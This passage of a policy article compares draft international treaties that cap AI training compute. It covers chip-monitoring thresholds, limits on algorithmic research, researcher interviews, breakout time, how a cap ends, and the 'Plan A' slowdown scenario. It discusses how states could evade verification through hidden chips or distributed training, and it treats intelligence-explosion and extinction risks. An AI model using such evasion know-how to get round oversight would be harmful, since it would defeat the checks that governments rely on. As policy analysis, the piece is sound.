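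Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few private individuals own that many and smaller clusters would be even harder to find. They estimate that 16 H100s, running half the time with faster, less precise arithmetic, would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. At that speed, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could reach the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in about ten weeks. Rahman's figures for distributed training imply that two such clusters could reach even the main cap.

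The treaty gives countries a reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol did. Members could buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders would normally get none. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply.

Members would normally begin with sanctions against violators. Any member with credible evidence of a violation could then sabotage a project, seize its chips or attack the site, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review whether the attack complied with the treaty.

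The inspection rules have a serious gap. A country must open a suspicious site within 24 hours if the council calls for an inspection, but the council can do so only by consensus. As drafted, the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other would have to rely on its intelligence services and, if they found a violation, choose between tolerating it and attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to act, but that is easier to believe when the target is a small state.

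### Why the cap needs limits on research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here, for three reasons. First, algorithms improve steadily. If they become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring also falls threefold each year. A threshold that starts at 16 H100s would fall below a single chip within three years. Second, progress can come in jumps. By an estimate they cite, the Transformer delivered roughly two years of progress at once. Third, somebody might find a way to build AI that needs far less computation than today's methods.

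The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would decide which projects governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host forbidden research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

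Whether a treaty needs all these limits depends on how long it is meant to last. If efficiency under a worldwide cap triples each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would in effect loosen a hundredfold in about four years. A pause of a year or two might therefore work without limits on research, but a pause of decades could not. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, thinks governments would need some limits on research for any pause longer than a few months.

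### Checking what researchers do

Monitoring chips won't reveal much algorithmic research, so inspectors would have to monitor the researchers instead. Eight H100s would have been enough for half of the improvements studied in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and the treaty does not regulate clusters twice that size.

Few people work on frontier AI. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors on the published papers and announcements of six leading developers. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the number critical to frontier models is in the hundreds. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and the largest chip companies have roughly a million employees.

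American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, with an official from the researcher's own country present if necessary. They would also track where these researchers worked and place auditors in former AI laboratories. An interviewer who did two interviews a day for 200 days a year would do 400 a year, so interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take 25 interviewers. Interviewing a million people twice a year would take 5,000 interviewers.

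Nobody knows how often such interviews would catch a liar. If ten of the 5,000 were working in secret, and interviewers identified half of them but wrongly suspected one honest researcher in 50, they would flag five secret workers and about 100 honest researchers. Whistleblowers, to whom the treaty would offer asylum, would help more against large projects than small ones. If each participant had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with 100 people would have an 87 per cent chance of being exposed that year, compared with 18 per cent for a project with ten.

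Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Governments might also keep inspectors out of classified research programmes, as they might with military data centres, leaving rivals unable to rule out a secret AI project. Inspectors would also learn much less from interviewing people once AI systems can do the research themselves, and this may soon matter more than either of the other weaknesses.

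Limits on research also raise questions about free inquiry. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is compatible with free speech. AI research would be a harder case than bomb design because it has far more peaceful uses. A method that makes general models cheaper to train may also make a medical model cheaper, and officials who could change which research is restricted would have a great deal of power over science.

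Scientists have sometimes accepted narrow limits on their research. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They drew up those rules themselves, and most of their field could carry on, whereas many AI researchers would lose their main line of work. The closest precedent for helping them is a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

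### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Operators defeating the monitoring |
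| Training limits | Better algorithms; new methods and longer reasoning | Distributed training; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can run on its own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the political obstacles are reversible, since a government can, for example, change its mind about inspections. The spread of methods and models is irreversible, so a government that waits until voters and rivals are ready may find that a cap no longer works. The ratings are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but the distinction behind them is sound.

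Limiting training is easier than limiting the use of a finished model because training takes many more chips. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough for the strongest open models, so a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored could run one. If such a model were dangerous, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters and check what they were computing.

Deleting the model would not be enough, because rival governments would have no proof that every copy was gone. Developers train large models on many chips at once and save versions along the way, so copies exist in many places before training ends. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, including one that could help build a dangerous successor.

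The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. That assumption now looks weak, since METR has found that Anthropic's models are already improving faster with help from AI. A treaty signed now might also have to limit how people use existing models.

### Setting the level by breakout time

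A cap has to leave time to react to a breakout, so governments could set its level by breakout time, the time a capable team would need to get from what the treaty permits to a dangerous system. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied this principle through limits on uranium and centrifuges that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

Breakout time is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear weapons, because better models speed up work on their successors, while enriched uranium does not speed up enrichment. Suppose ten steps separate today's models from a dangerous one, the first takes six months, and each later step takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. All ten steps would take about 27 months. A cap after the fifth step would leave less than seven months of breakout time, and a cap after the eighth would leave less than two. To keep a year of breakout time, governments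 would have to set the cap no later than the third step.

They would also need a margin for error. If they needed a breakout time of one year but feared that their estimate was three times too long, they would aim for three years. In the example, that is longer than the whole path, so even a cap at today's level would be too loose. They would have to slow a potential cheater by cutting the number of chips, or delete the best existing models, though nobody could verify the deletion.

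Scher and colleagues considered going further by having governments dismantle chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and relied instead on inspections and the threat of force. Breakout time is a way of choosing a cap, and inspectors would still check FLOP or chips. But the parties would first have to agree on a forecast, and Barnett points out that no reliable sign shows when a point of no return is near.

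### When would a cap end?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that would end once a stated goal was met. Most have a time limit, a withdrawal clause or both. After Japan gave notice, the Washington Naval Treaty ended when its minimum term of about 14 years ran out. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, after 30 years. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members don't recognize its withdrawal.

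Finke grades the ways a cap on computation could loosen or end. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty means that governments keep control of their own affairs. The columns are in Finke's order of importance, from most to least.

| What loosens or ends the cap | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the cap is permanent | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
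| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for loosening the cap, but it is hard to define. It might mean that paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output, or that researchers can explain the model's outputs from its internal workings. Companies would also work hard to satisfy the exact wording of any condition, and an opponent of loosening the cap could cause incidents on purpose.

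Finke therefore recommends a cap of five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for loosening it. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

Scher and colleagues' treaty favors keeping the cap, because it has no end date and the council can change it only by consensus, so either of the two powers could keep the cap in place. Finke's plan favors ending it, because a member that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposal and wait. Four months' notice also gives very little protection against a country that already has the chips, since 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in days.

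The length of pause needed depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a leading developer that must keep its risk below a fixed ceiling and still finish before its rival catches up. In one example, the pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the leader is only 12 months ahead, so the rival would have to pause too.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a treaty that would let AI advance, but slowly. The project calls it Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

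According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, the two countries would take joint control of new chips and trace existing ones. The project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of the existing chips. They would move the chips to data centres, and each country could inspect those in the other's territory. The two would then together raise a ceiling on AI capability until about 2035, when AI would match the best human experts. They would hold the ceiling there for about five years, while AI systems in heavily guarded data centres worked on making more powerful AI safe.

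The two countries would let each other see all their research instead of banning it. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the plan. Each country could then watch for dangerous discoveries, and inspectors would not have to work out whether a scientist was doing forbidden work.

The AI Futures Project doesn't want the pause to last many decades. Treaties break down, and the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow have now expired. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually put dangerous training within reach of a university laboratory. And a cheater could use the 1.5 per cent of chips that nobody found, though the project calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. Today's stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 per cent is 300,000. At one-third use, those chips could complete a run of 10^27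 FLOP in under four months. The plan therefore relies on a decisive lead taking far more than one such run, and the difference would shrink if the hidden project had better algorithms.

Compute would keep growing during the pause, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers this the pause's main danger. In the scenario, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, if the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would be 25 times as fast and take about two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. Growing compute also shortens the time for a response in Gan's model, where the agreement lasts about 19 months.

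Plan A relies on a threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within America's reach. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy both the American data centres and the factories that could replace them, which by then would make up much of the economy. It would also expect to lose its own data centres in return. Fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking in a nuclear standoff, but here it would stop China from punishing the cheater.

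Forethought would rather freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. It argues that governments could easily add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. Barnett's ratings suggest a problem with this, since a better algorithm is almost impossible to take back, while chips can at least be switched off. Forethought acknowledges that software would leak to secret projects more easily than hardware, and isn't sure which approach is safer. Freezing chips while limiting research would avoid both problems, but it would be the hardest to enforce and would give up the most benefits.

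### What critics object to

A long pause would delay new medicines, economic growth and any help AI could give against other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI, the American lead and some secrets, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They think these losses are justified to avoid what they regard as at least a 10 per cent risk of human extinction. Readers who think the risk is far smaller have little reason to agree.

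Plan A would give up less. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year during the plan's slowdown, and that only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. Those figures depend on AI being powerful enough to transform the economy even when restrained. If it isn't, the plan would give up more and there would be less to fear.

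Others worry about who would hold the power. Inspectors would know where the chips were, what they computed and what leading researchers were doing, and governments could misuse this information to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a good reason to fear having no treaty, but a council of two governments, each with a veto over everyone else's large-scale computing, would be just as powerful. Forethought also worries that under Plan A, China would nearly catch up with the United States in chips and algorithms, and would be in a stronger position if the deal collapsed.

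Fist, Khan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worth the downsides. They would have governments define in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Governments would wait until AI crossed one before giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Until then, any measure should target only serious and irreversible harm, have few downsides if the danger never comes, speed up the use of existing AI if possible, avoid penalizing cautious companies and countries, and avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse.

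Fist and colleagues recommend several of the same first steps as Barnett, including more openness from AI companies and better technology for verifying agreements, but they disagree with him about whether to wait before imposing limits. A threshold works only if somebody can see AI approaching it, and Barnett thinks governments may recognize the dangerous point only after AI has passed it. Fist and colleagues worry more that governments would regulate badly, and that a public backlash against AI would produce crude measures such as broad bans on data centres.
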